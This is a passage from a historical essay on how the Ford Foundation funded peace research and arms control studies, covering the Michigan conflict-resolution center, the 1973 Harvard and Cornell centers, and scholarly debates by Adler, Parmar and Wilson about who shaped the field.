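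The timing was bad, because the Behavioral Sciences Program, the part of Ford most likely to favor a journal full of psychology and mathematics, closed in the year the *Journal* first appeared. Berelson thought the program might have made enemies by starting projects on its own initiative, by refusing to give departments money to spend as they pleased, and by seeming to some people to have a "line". None of this concerned peace research, but after the program closed, the Michigan group had no obvious office to apply to at Ford, because Boulding's purpose was neither area studies nor the Western alliance.

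### Other reasons for weakness

The center faced anticommunist suspicion as well as Ford's apparent indifference. Browning writes that in 1959 people almost automatically labeled its work "pinko Communist". The label was unfair, since the group mostly respected established authority, but its scholars were dissenters. In *Meditations in an emergency*, an MIT dissertation, Burks (2017) argues that they used the language of social science to oppose the Cold War and to challenge the idea that it was inevitable. Some dissented more openly. Boulding started a vigil against nuclear testing on the Michigan campus in 1958, and in March 1965 he helped plan the first teach-in on the Vietnam War, an all-night session of lectures and debates that drew more than 2,000 students. McGeorge Bundy, who would soon become Ford's president, was then a White House official defending the war, but nothing connects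 him with the center's shortage of money.

The center also had few customers in government. In 1959 its members voted to accept no classified research, though they later did much unclassified work for federal agencies, including the Defense Department. Boulding's main practical proposal was a worldwide network of "social data stations", which would collect figures on population, growth and public attitudes and warn of approaching conflict as weather stations warn of storms. It would have been hard to say which official in Washington should pay for such a network, whereas the Air Force had a clear use for a study of bomber bases.

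Critics could also say that peace research did not deliver what it had promised. According to Harty and Modell (1991), in *The First Conflict Resolution Movement, 1956-1971*, its founders hoped to produce a theory of human conflict and a new profession that could advise policy makers, but the theory never appeared. Kerman, who was sympathetic, admitted that the scholars did not even agree on what counted as "conflict". The criticism is fair, but security studies had no general theory either. Its scholars could get by without one because they answered narrower questions, such as whether a particular missile would survive an attack.

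Finally, the center was badly placed inside the university. It had no degree program or fellowships of its own, so it depended on departments that had little interest in lending it students or professors. In 1966 it hired Charles McClelland, a well-regarded political scientist, as director, partly to win over the political science department. The department did not give him an office, and he left after a year. He had described the center as "broke" because it could not start anything new. By 1968 the center had about $22,000 a year for administration and had spent two years in a decaying building more than a mile from campus.

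In July 1971 the dean recommended closing the center. According to SNAC's archival history, *University of Michigan. Center for Research on Conflict Resolution*, the stated reasons were the loss of influential professors, the failure to attract private donations, and university-wide budget cuts. Hefner suspected that the real reason was political. The center had been involved with Students for a Democratic Society, which for a time shared its offices, and with the Black Action Movement, a campaign by Black students at the university. The financial reasons are believable, because McClelland had described much the same problems four years earlier. But the center's lack of money and supporters also made it easier to close if administrators disliked its politics. The *Journal* continued after the center closed.

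### The European institutes

Peace research did better in several European countries. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist, led the founding of a peace research institute in Oslo in 1959, the same year as the Michigan center. The institute started the *Journal of Peace Research* in 1964. The Swedish government set up an institute in Stockholm in 1966, and the German state of Hesse founded one in Frankfurt in 1970. All three still exist. In the United States, neither the federal government nor any state supported a comparable institute in those years. Michigan is a public university, so its promise to pay the center's directors was a modest form of public support, but a dean could end it in one summer.

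The Oslo institute became a leader in the statistical study of war that Richardson and Singer had pioneered. *The Role of Datasets on Scientific Influence within Conflict Research*, a study of how articles in the field built on one another, traced one main line of influence and found that about a third of the articles in it came from a center at the Oslo institute. The Norwegian Research Council helped fund nine articles in that line and Norway's defense ministry helped fund four, while Ford was among the smaller supporters.

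Comparison with the European institutes makes it harder to blame the American field's weakness on its ideas. Scholars in Oslo used similar methods and had no general theory of conflict either, but they had their own institute, and public money helped them keep going while their work improved. A large direct grant from Ford might have done the same for Michigan, and by 1973 the foundation was willing to support Cornell's Peace Studies Program. But there was also a political difference. Scholars at Michigan who questioned deterrence were attacking the central defense policy of the government that paid them. Scholars in Norway and Sweden were not, because their countries had no nuclear weapons of their own.

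## The university arms control centers of 1973

Most of the leading American experts on arms control in the early 1970s had come to the subject through the Second World War and the atomic bomb, and they had trained few younger people. McGeorge Bundy, Ford's president, and Paul Doty, who led the talks with Soviet scientists, feared that after this wartime generation "there would be no successor generation to replace them", according to an unpublished memorandum by Steven Miller, a longtime member of the center that Doty founded at Harvard (quoted in Evangelista, 2025, *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States*). In March 1973 Ford's trustees set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on international security and arms control.

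### Why there were so few successors

The fear was also a criticism, perhaps unintended, of Ford's own grants in the 1960s. Most of that money had gone to people with established reputations or to meetings among them, as with the grants to Robert Bowie's center at Harvard, the institute in London and Doty's own committee. Some of their work may have helped bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but none of it required them to teach graduate students.

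Bundy and Doty probably exaggerated the danger a little. Bundy was only in his early fifties, and younger specialists such as Morton Halperin and Joseph Nye were already well established. Harvard also filled eleven fellowships in the new program's first academic year, so people evidently wanted to study the subject, but they had lacked a place to do it. A young physicist who spent two years on missile accuracy would have fallen behind in physics, and few political science departments would have known how to use the results.

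### The grants

Ford's new program, International Security and Arms Control, was an example of field-building, which means funding people, centers, journals and meetings, rather than single studies, so that a subject can sustain itself. Ford's 1973 annual report described two purposes: training and supporting experts who could advise on arms control, and "replenishment of the intellectual capital" of the subject, by which it meant basic ideas and doctrines.

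Ford made its first awards to Harvard, Cornell, MIT and the Graduate Institute of International Studies in Geneva. Carl Kaysen, who had been Bundy's deputy in the White House, later recalled that Stanford received a similar grant at about the same time. Stanford's *Third Interim Report to the Ford Foundation* covers the year from March 1976, so if the reports were annual, its grant began in March 1974.

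| Recipient | Amount | Purpose and term |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard, 1973 | $3 million | A new program under Doty, probably for five years |
| Cornell, 1973 | $400,000 | The existing Peace Studies Program, for five years |
| MIT and Geneva, 1973 | Unknown | Research and training |
| Stanford, about 1974 | Unknown | Research and training |
| Harvard, 1977 | $4 million | A permanent center |
| Cornell, 1978 | $500,000 | An endowment |

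If all the early grants came out of the $4.5 million, Harvard received two-thirds of it and Cornell 9 percent, which left about $1.1 million for the other three. Kaysen's description of Harvard's grant as "the first and largest" roughly supports this.

Sources disagree about the form of that grant. Miller gives the figure as $3 million, but Kendall, in *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence*, a Harvard Crimson article of May 1977, wrote that Ford had given Doty's program "smaller annual grants since 1973". Both could be right if Ford promised $3 million in 1973 and paid it in yearly installments. Over five years that would be $600,000 a year, which a student reporter could easily have taken for a series of separate grants, each much smaller than the $4 million in the headline. Five years was the length of Cornell's grant and the time between the program's founding and its move to a permanent home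 in 1978. Miller may instead have added up several separate awards. Ford's grant file would show which explanation is right.

According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Ford was by 1979 the biggest funder of arms control studies, both in the United States and abroad. The archive's guide gives no figures for other funders, and the comparison presumably covers only private donors, since it could hardly include all government spending on the subject. The claim is believable, partly because Ford had little competition and apparently needed only a few million dollars to lead the field. Arms control was a minor interest even within Ford. In the 1970s about 80 percent of the International Division's budget went to grantees in developing countries, and arms control shared the rest with several other subjects, including population. Ford was also cutting its budgets in those years because its assets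 had lost value.

### What Harvard built

Doty's Program for Science and International Affairs began in offices he had found in the chemistry department. It formally belonged to Bowie's old center, whose library and cafeteria it used. By its second year it had 21 research fellows and a directing staff of four. Henry Kissinger spoke at its inauguration and told the new group "to rebuild the stock of intellectual capital" on international security, which he joked that he had exhausted in the past decade. The remark appears in *The CSIA Seeks Stability at the K-School*, a 1982 article by Blinken, a student journalist who later became secretary of state. Kissinger's phrase closely resembles one in Ford's annual report, so someone had probably shown him the grant papers or written both.

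The program was meant to train scientists and political scientists together. A physicist can calculate how accurate a missile must be to destroy a silo, but may not see why a government would refuse a treaty that leaves it safer. A political scientist may have the opposite problem. Doty split his time equally between the program and the biochemistry department. His deputy, Albert Carnesale, was a nuclear engineer who had helped negotiate the 1972 agreements, and the physicist Richard Garwin spent 1974–75 there. Members with similar interests formed working groups, each expected to produce a book or a set of articles.

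The leaders were more evenly mixed than the fellows. By 1977–78 most research topics were political, such as Soviet policy, alliances and the spread of nuclear weapons, though some fellows worked on technical subjects like the command and control of nuclear forces. The topics were broader than the program's origins would suggest, and two of them would have suited Michigan's old center for peace research. Gene Sharp was studying nonviolent struggle, and Randall Forsberg, a graduate student from MIT, was asking whether disarmament was desirable and feasible.

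Doty and Carnesale also taught undergraduates. According to the Belfer Center, as Doty's center is now called, their course "Technology, War, and Peace" had 62 students in 1979–80, 15 of them graduate students. Only two graduate students had registered for Thomas Schelling's course on economics and national security in 1960.

The program's journal, *International Security*, first appeared in 1976. After two years it had more than 3,000 subscribers, and MIT Press took over publication in July 1978. Its early contributors included the former defense secretary Robert McNamara, the Israeli politician Shimon Peres and Louis Sohn, a veteran of the 1960 summer study. The journal had a much easier start than Michigan's *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. The Belfer Center's *2025 Center-Wide Activities* reports that *International Security* ranked first that year, presumably among international relations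 journals, in impact factor, a measure of how often other articles cite a journal.

By Miller's count, more than 400 research fellows passed through the center in its first 25 years. Only a little over 50 fellows and graduate students had spent time there by 1978, so most of the 400 came later, when other donors were also supporting the center. The MacArthur Foundation, for example, began funding work on international security in 1984. Ford's grants paid for the early years, when Doty had to show that the idea worked.

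### The road to Washington

The Belfer Center's *BCSIA Annual Report, 1977-1978* lists 41 former members of the research staff with their jobs at the time. About half were at universities, from Stanford to Tel Aviv and Freiburg. Seven worked for the American government or its armed forces, including two each at the State and Defense departments, and several more were at research institutes in Washington. Blinken reported that by 1982 about 35 percent of the center's fellows ended up in Washington. This figure may be higher because it includes people at institutes and those who went into government later. Within five years, the program was supplying both professors and officials, as Bundy and Doty had wanted.

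The program's senior members also moved in and out of government. Nye, who advised the program, helped write a study of nuclear power that the Carter administration quickly built into its policy in 1977, and he became a deputy undersecretary of state. Carter nominated Carnesale to chair the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but he never served because Reagan won the 1980 election. This movement slowed under Reagan because, Doty explained, until 1982 there "just wasn't that much going on in Washington" on arms control.

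Martin Sherwin, a historian of the arms race then visiting Harvard, told Blinken that some research centers made "too much of an effort to find creative uses for nuclear weapons". He wanted them to be serious critics who did not share the assumptions of the people whose work they evaluated. Blinken thought Harvard's center was perhaps a little closer to this ideal than to the centers Sherwin criticized. Doty admitted to "an arms control bias", and his colleague Michael Nacht was pleased that the center was seen as "quite dovish by the hawks and quite hawkish by the doves".

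Nacht's remark is a weak defense, since a position halfway between two others can still be wrong. A better defense is that the center took in people like Forsberg and Sharp, who questioned much of what its advisers had spent their careers on.

### Cornell's critics

The chemist Franklin Long, who had gone to Moscow with Doty in 1967, founded Cornell's Peace Studies Program three years before it received Ford's grant. Kaysen remembered the grant as having created the program, but Evangelista corrects him. The program was the only one of Ford's American centers with "peace" in its name, and Evangelista, who teaches at Cornell, says the choice was deliberate.

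The Cornell program's first project was a study of the American air war in Indochina. Physicists and political scientists who opposed the war used public sources to estimate the harm to civilians and the long-term damage to the environment. The resulting book came out in 1972, and military academies were still assigning it in the 21st century. Bundy's foundation could therefore see what sort of work the program did when it made its grant. Bundy had helped expand American involvement in Vietnam and could easily have found a reason to leave Cornell out.

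Cornell later became better known for critics of the arms race, such as the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Kurt Gottfried, than for future officials. Ashton Carter of Harvard's center and William Perry of Stanford's both served as secretary of defense, but no one from Cornell's program has. Evangelista suggests this may be because Ithaca has no train station and few flights, so the faculty seldom commute to Washington. The air war study suggests, more simply, that the program attracted critics from the beginning.

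The contrast with Harvard is real but easy to exaggerate. Long had been an assistant director of the government's arms control agency and a presidential adviser, and he sat on the Harvard program's advisory committee. President Nixon refused to make him head of the National Science Foundation because Long opposed missile defenses, as did most of Doty's group. Stanford, too, could be frank with Ford. In the interim report, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg told the foundation that the official arms talks had at best sped up improvements in the quality of weapons, and at worst had set a floor as well as a ceiling for their numbers.

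Still, Ford gave Cornell only $80,000 a year, compared with perhaps $600,000 for Harvard. Cornell's isolation, its smaller ambitions and Bundy's ties to Harvard probably all contributed to the gap.

### Martinis in Aspen

People at Harvard's center tell a story that Bundy and Doty thought up the university centers over a pitcher of martinis at a summer arms control meeting in Aspen, Colorado, and sketched the plan on a napkin. Miller says the story "might even be true". He is more certain that Bundy made the program a personal priority, avoided the foundation's normal procedures, and gave large, long-term grants on Ford's own initiative to a few universities he thought could lead the field.

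Bundy did follow some formal procedures. He convened a panel of consultants, and the trustees voted on the money after receiving its report. They also had a 20-page Ford Foundation staff paper, *Europe and the United States in a changing world* (1973), which reviewed Ford's role in arms control along with several other subjects. Ford was informal mainly in how it chose the recipients. Evangelista remarks that scholars like Doty and Kissinger did not have to spend much time on proposals.

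The trustees voted in March, and Harvard already had fellows in place in the academic year that began that fall. Choosing a person and a purpose in advance kept established professors from dividing the money among themselves, as they had done with Ford's earlier grants at Harvard and Michigan. The purpose was fixed, so Harvard professors could not claim Doty's money for other subjects, such as Middle Eastern languages.

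A scholar whom Bundy did not know had no obvious way to compete. The people who ran and advised the centers were mostly old colleagues. In 1977–78, Doty's advisory committee included Long from Cornell and three professors from MIT, according to the Belfer Center's annual report. Two of the three, Jack Ruina and George Rathjens, had been in Moscow with Doty and Long ten years earlier. Coit Blacker and William Lowrance went from fellowships at Harvard to posts at Stanford. Enid Schoettle, a fellow in 1974–75, was working at the Ford Foundation by 1978.

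Bundy also stayed in contact with the program. In May 1978, a year after the $4 million grant, he told the Harvard Arms Control Seminar that "the balance of terror is very sturdy indeed," according to The Harvard Crimson. He called analysts who set acceptable levels of death "inhuman" and thought the United States could defend itself with far fewer weapons than it had.

None of this was improper, since the field had so few experts that a funder could hardly avoid supporting people with personal ties to one another. But the people best able to judge the centers were often connected to them. When Blinken asked about Harvard's center, a Ford spokesman called it "clearly one of, if not the dominant one in its field". He may have been right, but he was describing Ford's own largest investment.

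### Making the centers permanent

Ford did not intend to fund the centers forever, so it gave Harvard and Cornell endowments, capital whose income would support the work permanently. The Harvard Crimson reported the $4 million for Harvard in May 1977. Doty's program would become the Center for Science and International Affairs, the first of six research centers planned for the Kennedy School of Government, and it moved there on July 1, 1978. The school's associate dean, Ira Jackson, told Kendall that the center would no longer need to do "job shop" studies for the government or depend on outside grants from year to year. The program had been doing some government work, including a study for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on how to store used nuclear fuel.

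Jackson was too optimistic. Ford's gift ensured that the center would continue, but not that it would stay the same size. A $4 million endowment that pays out 5 percent yields $200,000 a year, perhaps a third of what Ford had been giving. Harvard added some money from its own fundraising for public policy, but the center shrank at first. It had 18 research fellows in 1977–78, some for only one term, and 10 scholars and professionals in 1979–80, when it held a symposium on missile defense with the Army and a workshop on energy with the Department of Energy. It was still receiving money from Ford in 1982, and the Belfer family endowed it again in 1997.

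Cornell's endowment was smaller and had more conditions. In a letter of December 1978, Ford offered $500,000 if Cornell would add $250,000. The fund was to support the Peace Studies Program for ten years and then become a permanent endowment. Cornell also had to give the program $30,000 a year on top of the fund's income, and to increase that amount as the university's budget grew. Cornell's president, Frank Rhodes, accepted and wrote to Bundy that the university would also look for additional endowment to protect the yearly income from inflation.

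At 5 percent, the $750,000 fund would bring in $37,500 a year. Cornell's $30,000 would have raised the program's annual income to $67,500, not far below the $80,000 a year of the first grant. Without it, the program would have less than half of what the first grant had provided, at a time of high inflation.

Evangelista writes that Cornell never paid the annual contribution, though the university's center for international studies provided some office space and administrative help. Judith Reppy, a member of the program, discovered the commitment a few years later. In October 1983, at her prompting, Cornell vice president Robert Barker drafted a memorandum warning that the university might be "delinquent". He wrote of the additional endowment that Rhodes had promised, "We have not done this." Later appeals also failed, including a letter from Evangelista in 2016. By then the missing payments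 would have totaled more than $1 million, even if the annual $30,000 had never increased.

Evangelista was a party to this dispute, but he quotes the letters, and their terms are fairly clear. He blames the outcome on how hard such promises are to enforce once a foundation's interests change and its staff forget what they agreed. This explanation fits Ford, since Bundy left in May 1979, five months after the offer. It fits Cornell less well, because Rhodes remained president until 1995. Cornell knew about the promise in 1983 and still did not pay, probably because it had concluded that nobody at Ford would ask about it.

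Harvard's administration offered the center permanent offices in the Kennedy School's new building instead of matching funds. The center still occupies them.

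## How far Ford's patronage shaped questions and methods

Ford had more effect on who could study war and weapons, and in what kind of institution, than on what they concluded. None of the main methods in the seven cases began with the foundation. RAND developed systems analysis on an Air Force contract, Thomas Schelling adapted his idea of stability from economics, and a British meteorologist devised the arms race equations.

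RAND and MIT count as one case here but have separate rows, because Ford's part in each was so different.

| Case | Date | Ford's money | Other patrons | Stated purpose | Main method | Closeness to government | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 1948–52 | About $1 million, at least partly a loan | Air Force | Working capital, then broader research | Systems analysis | Very close: the Air Force was the main customer | RAND, systems analysis |
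| MIT's Center for International Studies | From the early 1950s | Unknown | CIA and other agencies | Research on development and communication | Field work, social science | Very close: CIA contracts until 1966 | A political science department |
| Harvard, Columbia and California | 1958–65 | $30.4 million in 1965, a small part of it for security | Federal agencies, the universities | International studies | Area studies, economics, some bargaining theory | Fairly close: many professors advised officials | Chairs, buildings, centers |
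| Harvard–MIT arms control circle | 1958–72 | No specific grant known | Johnson Foundation; Twentieth Century Fund as publisher | Making arms control a subject of study | Private seminar, reasoning about stability | Close: about half the seminar's members were consultants | A common vocabulary, *Strategy and Arms Control* |
| Institute for Strategic Studies | From 1958 | $700,000 in two early grants | Rockefeller | A British, then international, institute | Conferences, study groups, counts of forces | Close: officials checked its facts | The institute and its publications |
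| Talks with Soviet scientists | 1963–75 | Unknown | American and Soviet academies, as hosts | Joint study of disarmament | Private meetings | Close: officials briefed the Americans | Personal contacts, a disputed part in the 1972 treaty |
| Peace research at Michigan | 1959–71 | At most $418,000 | Carnegie, small donors, the university, federal agencies | International studies, race relations | Equations, games, statistics | Distant, despite some federal contracts | *Journal of Conflict Resolution* |
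| University arms control centers | From 1973 | About $9 million by 1978 | The universities, later MacArthur | Training successors, renewing ideas | Fellowships for scientists and political scientists together | Close at Harvard, less so at Cornell | The centers, *International Security* |

Ford gave its most deliberate support to groups that officials listened to but did not run, such as the London institute, Paul Doty's committee and Harvard's 1973 center. It gave less support, or less direct support, to RAND, which was closer to the government, and to the Michigan center, which was further from it. Eight cases are too few to prove that this was a policy, but the pattern fits the Gaither committee's 1949 goal of research that officials would use.

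### Four ways to shape a field

A patron can choose people, choose the form their work takes, reserve money for certain topics, or favor work written for a certain audience.

Ford's choice of people mattered most in 1973, when McGeorge Bundy approached Doty and a few universities instead of holding an open competition. Doty's center then chose more than 400 fellows over 25 years, so Ford's decision indirectly affected those choices too. The talks with Soviet scientists also depended on the choice of Doty, whom officials trusted. Nothing suggests that Ford had any say in hiring Albert Wohlstetter or anyone else at RAND. Choosing people also gives a patron only limited control, since Doty's center took in Randall Forsberg and Gene Sharp, whose questions about disarmament and nonviolence were far from those of its founders.

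The best example of Ford choosing the form of the work is in London, where Denis Healey wanted money to circulate articles but got an institute because Ford would not make so small a grant. The form of the work can also affect its methods. People can test an argument about missiles in one evening's seminar, but a statistical record of every war since 1815 requires years of steady salaries. A patron who pays for conferences and one-year visits will therefore tend to get essays and simple models, whatever its officers think of statistics. This may be part of why the data sets flourished in Oslo. Patrons also do not always get the results they intend. Ford's center at Stanford gave behavioral scientists a year to think and talk, and several of them used it to start peace research.

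Before 1973 Ford seldom reserved money for the study of weapons, though it did so in its grants to London and to Doty's committee. It reserved a great deal for economic development and the study of foreign regions, and development came to take most of the research money at Harvard's Center for International Affairs. The largest effect of Ford's earmarks on security studies in the 1960s may have been to draw good scholars into other subjects. At Michigan, where Ford gave money for international studies in general, area specialists got most of it. Ford avoided this in 1973 by making grants specifically for arms control.

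Ford's own influence is hardest to find in the choice of audience. Most of the groups in the table wrote for officials, and this affected their questions. An official can use an answer about whether a particular missile would survive an attack, but can do little with Kenneth Boulding's conclusion that the sovereign state is obsolete. But the Air Force and the CIA had brought scholars and officials together before Ford spent much on the subject. Ford's money probably made it easier to write for officials without a government contract, as at Harvard and in London, but scholars would have had that audience without Ford.

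### Adler: the experts did it

Three scholars have offered broader explanations of how the field developed, but they differ over who shaped it most. Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, gives the main credit to the experts. He calls them an epistemic community, meaning a network of recognized experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal.

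Adler starts from the fact that no one had fought a nuclear war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Leaders had no experience to go by, so their expectations depended on abstract models made by a small group of Americans. He describes what followed as a kind of evolution. The experts developed ideas about arms control, and the American government selected some of them as the basis for negotiation. Those ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and became the starting point for the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. Adler presents this as an alternative to structural realism, which explains what states do mainly by how power is distributed among them.

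One faction in his community traced conflict to the clashing interests of states, while another thought that weapons themselves caused tension and should be reduced. The two factions could work together because both wanted arms control in the short term. Schelling and Jerome Wiesner, for example, disagreed about comprehensive agreements but attended the same seminar.

There is good evidence that the ideas spread. The book version of the *Daedalus* issue on arms control sold out a printing of 20,000 copies, the publisher printed more, and President Kennedy was among the readers. But Kennedy gave jobs to members of the seminar, so some of the people selecting ideas for the government had produced those ideas themselves. That makes the community's influence look stronger, but it makes the government's selection a less independent test of the ideas' quality. Adler lists other reasons the Soviets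 had for signing the treaty, including the American lead in technology, the arrival of missiles with several warheads and the hope of saving money for the civilian economy. If those reasons were enough, the treaty might have looked much the same without the experts.

Adler's summary of his argument mentions experts and governments but no foundations, though Ford fits into it fairly easily. Ford did little to produce the original ideas and had no part in the government's selection of them, but it helped to spread them through London and the Soviet talks, and later to sustain them at the university centers. Adler's work was itself a small example. Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs, which Ford had founded, paid for part of his research, and he thanked Schelling and Joseph Nye for comments. His history therefore had some support from the arms controllers it describes, though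 that does not make it wrong.

### Parmar: networks for American power

The political scientist Inderjeet Parmar argues that the patrons had the main influence. *Foundation Networks and American Hegemony* (Parmar, 2012) argues that Ford, Carnegie and Rockefeller cooperated with the American state for decades to build networks of scholars, officials and institutions, and that these networks made American leadership of the world seem natural. Parmar takes his idea of hegemony from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who used the word for rule that depends on people accepting the ideas of the powerful as common sense. In his account, foundations can shape scholarship without telling scholars what to write, because they support the conferences, fellowships and journals where only some ideas become respectable.

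In *Foundations of the American Century*, Parmar finds that foundations sometimes acted ahead of the government, promoting an active American role in the world in the 1930s, when the government was still inclined to stay out. The historian Sackley (2014), in her review *The Power Elite*, considers this the most original part of the book. She also credits him with showing that, before the Cold War began, foundations supported realism, the approach to international relations that puts power and security first. However, these foundations were Rockefeller and Carnegie, while Ford was then a Detroit charity giving money to museums. By the time Ford became a national foundation, the government had already adopted most of the policy that it was supposedly preparing the public for.

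Sackley accepts that foundation trustees and foreign policy officials belonged to the same small world of law firms, corporations and elite universities, but she points out that other scholars had shown this thirty years earlier. Times Higher Education's review, *Foundations of the American Century* (2012), is more favorable and praises Parmar for adding new archival evidence to that older work. Sackley's main complaint is that the foundations in Parmar's account hardly change between 1930 and the present. She wanted to know whether their officers argued with one another and how recipients used the money for their own purposes.

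The Ford cases support her view, since they do not show a foundation pursuing one steady purpose. Bernard Berelson's Behavioral Sciences Program made enemies and closed in 1957. Bundy, who had opposed private talks with Soviet scientists while working for Kennedy, paid for them when he ran Ford. At Michigan, the faculty rather than Ford decided how little of Ford's money peace research would get.

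William Inboden, a foreign policy scholar, criticizes Parmar from the other side in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Conspiracy Philanthropy*. He agrees that the foundations worked closely with universities and the government to support American involvement abroad, which he says most people would find "unremarkable, even positive". He objects that Parmar treats American power as harmful without showing that it was, and writes as if there had been no Nazi Germany or Soviet Union to respond to. This is a reasonable objection to Parmar's judgment of American power, but it barely affects the account of who funded whom, which readers could accept whether or not they approve of American leadership.

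A more serious difficulty is deciding what evidence would count against Parmar. Ford gave millions of dollars to the World Social Forum, a gathering of critics of globalization, and Parmar suggested that the purpose was to restrain their criticism. By the same reasoning, Ford's grant to Cornell, whose scholars had just published a study of the damage done by American bombing in Indochina, would be meant to tame them. But a refusal to fund Cornell would also have confirmed his theory. Parmar could answer that we should look at the whole network, in which Cornell got $80,000 a year and Harvard perhaps $600,000. This argument is better because evidence could count against it. If Ford's files showed that Cornell had asked for only $80,000, for instance, the difference would mean much less.

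Parmar's account fits MIT and London best. At MIT, a CIA official suggested what Ford should support and then directed a center that received Ford's money. In London, Ford helped people who wanted to keep Britain from drifting into neutralism. The account fits less well where the recipients wanted things that American officials disliked or had no use for, as Boulding did.

### Wilson: weapons research and the case against disarmament

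In *Strange stability*, Wilson (2025) examines what the scientists did for weapons makers and the government. He disputes both parts of the usual story, that independent experts discovered strategic stability and that they used it to restrain the military. He told the Harvard Gazette that strategists were calling for American bombers and missiles to be protected before they had a theory of stability, and that they later used the theory flexibly, "often as a justification for policies they preferred for other reasons".

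The dates of RAND's bomber-base study support him on this. Wohlstetter's team briefed the Air Force on how to protect its bombers in 1953, five years before Schelling's 1958 paper on the fear of surprise attack. The team wanted the bombers to survive so that they could destroy Soviet industry, and Schelling later argued for similar protection for a different reason.

The other reasons, in Wilson's view, had to do with employment. Many leading arms controllers consulted for weapons contractors or military laboratories, and he finds that they always argued for more research and development. His dissertation describes an early case from the 1960s, when government consultants considered using lasers against ballistic missiles. Their calculations and experiments for these classified discussions helped to found nonlinear optics, a new branch of physics. In this case, the government's interest in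 a weapon shaped basic science directly, without the need for a foundation.

Wilson thinks these ties also help explain why the experts dismissed disarmament. They argued that it would be impossible to verify and that, since nobody could erase the knowledge of how to make bombs, the first country to rearm would have a dangerous advantage. He calls the argument "very convenient" for the research organizations they represented. It was, but it could still be correct. A few hidden missiles would matter more if each side had 10 vulnerable ones than if each had hundreds. To show that money influenced the experts' reasoning, one would need evidence that they accepted weak arguments for research that they would have rejected elsewhere.

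Critics might reply to Wilson that many of the same scientists fought hard against missile defenses, which would have been worth a fortune to contractors. In *Strange Stability*, a favorable response to the book, the technology researcher Matias (2026) explains that Wilson attributes to the scientists a doctrine of "development without deployment", which let them oppose building a system while supporting further research on it. Wilson's most striking example is a *Scientific American* article against missile defense by the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin. They had submitted a draft in favor of the system, and the magazine's editors guided them toward opposing it. The article became a model for later scientists who wanted to challenge the government, though both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time. Publishers Weekly's *Strange Stability* also describes the book as showing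 that scientists had a financial incentive to escalate the arms race.

Reviewers have raised few objections so far. The main one, in a *Foreign Affairs* review of February 2026, is that the scientists gave policy makers useful ways to think but had less influence on nuclear decisions than people commonly believe, according to the summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *Strange Stability* (2026). This is also a problem for Adler, because the experts' independence matters less if officials mostly decided for reasons of their own. Wilson does not seem to have published a reply. He could say that experts who do not make decisions can still make some options look foolish, and that they did this to disarmament.

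Part of his argument could be tested. Schelling guessed that only about half the members of the Harvard–MIT seminar advised the defense establishment, and someone usually took minutes. If enough of the minutes survive, a historian could check whether the members without defense ties were more open to disarmament when they discussed the same proposal on the same evening. A difference would not prove that contracts changed anyone's mind, because members who disliked the military might have avoided consulting. But if there were no difference, it would be hard to maintain that the contracts had done so.

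In his Harvard Gazette interview, Wilson said that the scientists represented weapons contractors and other powerful institutions of the national security state, and this is the part of his work that matters most for judging Ford. His chapter titles "Concealing Conflicts", "Prioritizing Research" and "Destabilizing Disarmament" don't mention foundations. If he is right, the government and its suppliers had more influence than Ford on what arms controllers thought about disarmament, and Ford later paid some of the same people to train others.

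### Did Ford build the field before 1970?

Matthew Evangelista, the Cornell political scientist who wrote about Ford's centers, divides the history of security studies into four periods: secret government funding until the 1960s, foundation support in the 1970s and 1980s, decline after the Cold War, and a partial revival after the terrorist attacks of 2001. He describes these as ideal types, so each period contains something of the others. His dates put the height of foundation support later than the 1950s and 1960s, when Ford is often said to have built the field. Wilson's dissertation gives a similar order for the main institutions, with arms controllers first building their subject into a government agency and later using foundation money to create the university centers.

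The sums mostly support Evangelista. Ford's identifiable funding for the study of war and weapons before 1973 was about $1 million for RAND, $700,000 for London and at most $1.4 million of Harvard's 1965 grant. That comes to at most about $3.1 million over 25 years, or $124,000 a year. From 1973 to 1978 Ford committed about $9 million to the university centers, or $1.5 million a year, about twelve times the earlier rate.

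This comparison has some weaknesses. Half of the later money was endowment, which universities invest rather than spend. Consumer prices roughly doubled between 1960 and 1977. The earlier total omits the MIT center, the talks with Soviet scientists and Harvard's grants before 1965, because nobody has established how much of that money went to security. But even if the later figure is halved for inflation, the missing grants would have to exceed $15 million to make the two periods equal. That is very unlikely, given that Ford's whole award for London in 1965 was $550,000.

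Evangelista's first label is less satisfactory. The CIA supported MIT secretly, but the Air Force openly paid for RAND, where many of the field's methods originated. "Government funding, some of it secret" would be more accurate. The London institute does not fit the first period at all, since Ford paid for its creation in 1958.

The MacArthur Foundation gave more than Ford during the great age that Evangelista describes. Its program on international peace, which began in 1984, gave $133 million to 655 recipients in its first seven years. This was $19 million a year, far more than Ford had ever spent on the subject. Ford had paid for the centers a decade earlier, when there were few other private donors, so MacArthur had established places to fund.

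### What the dates show

Ford cannot have been the source of an idea that was in print before it paid anyone to work on it. Deterrence, a word whose history Wilson has traced, is a good example. English criminologists were using it in the 1850s for the effect of punishment on people who might commit crimes. They argued about whether criminals weighed gains against losses, and whether swift and certain punishment worked better than severe punishment. After the First World War, supporters of the League of Nations applied "deter" to states, and some wanted an international police force of bombers.

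American lawyers brought "deterrence" into the nuclear debate. Senator Brien McMahon, who had once led the Justice Department's criminal division, used the word in Congress in September 1951 to argue for more atomic weapons. Gordon Dean, another former Justice Department lawyer, used it in a book in 1953. In January 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles compared massive retaliation to a community's defenses against burglars. William Kaufmann, then at Princeton, replied in November that a threat to destroy Moscow over a local attack was not credible, and that the United States should "fit the punishment to the crime". Deterrence was the central concept in American security studies by 1955, before Ford had given Harvard or London any money for the subject.

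One exception is Richard Bissell's Ford-supported project, which took up massive retaliation in 1952 and 1953, before Dulles's speech. But Bissell had come to the question through government work, and there is no evidence that Kaufmann had read what he wrote.

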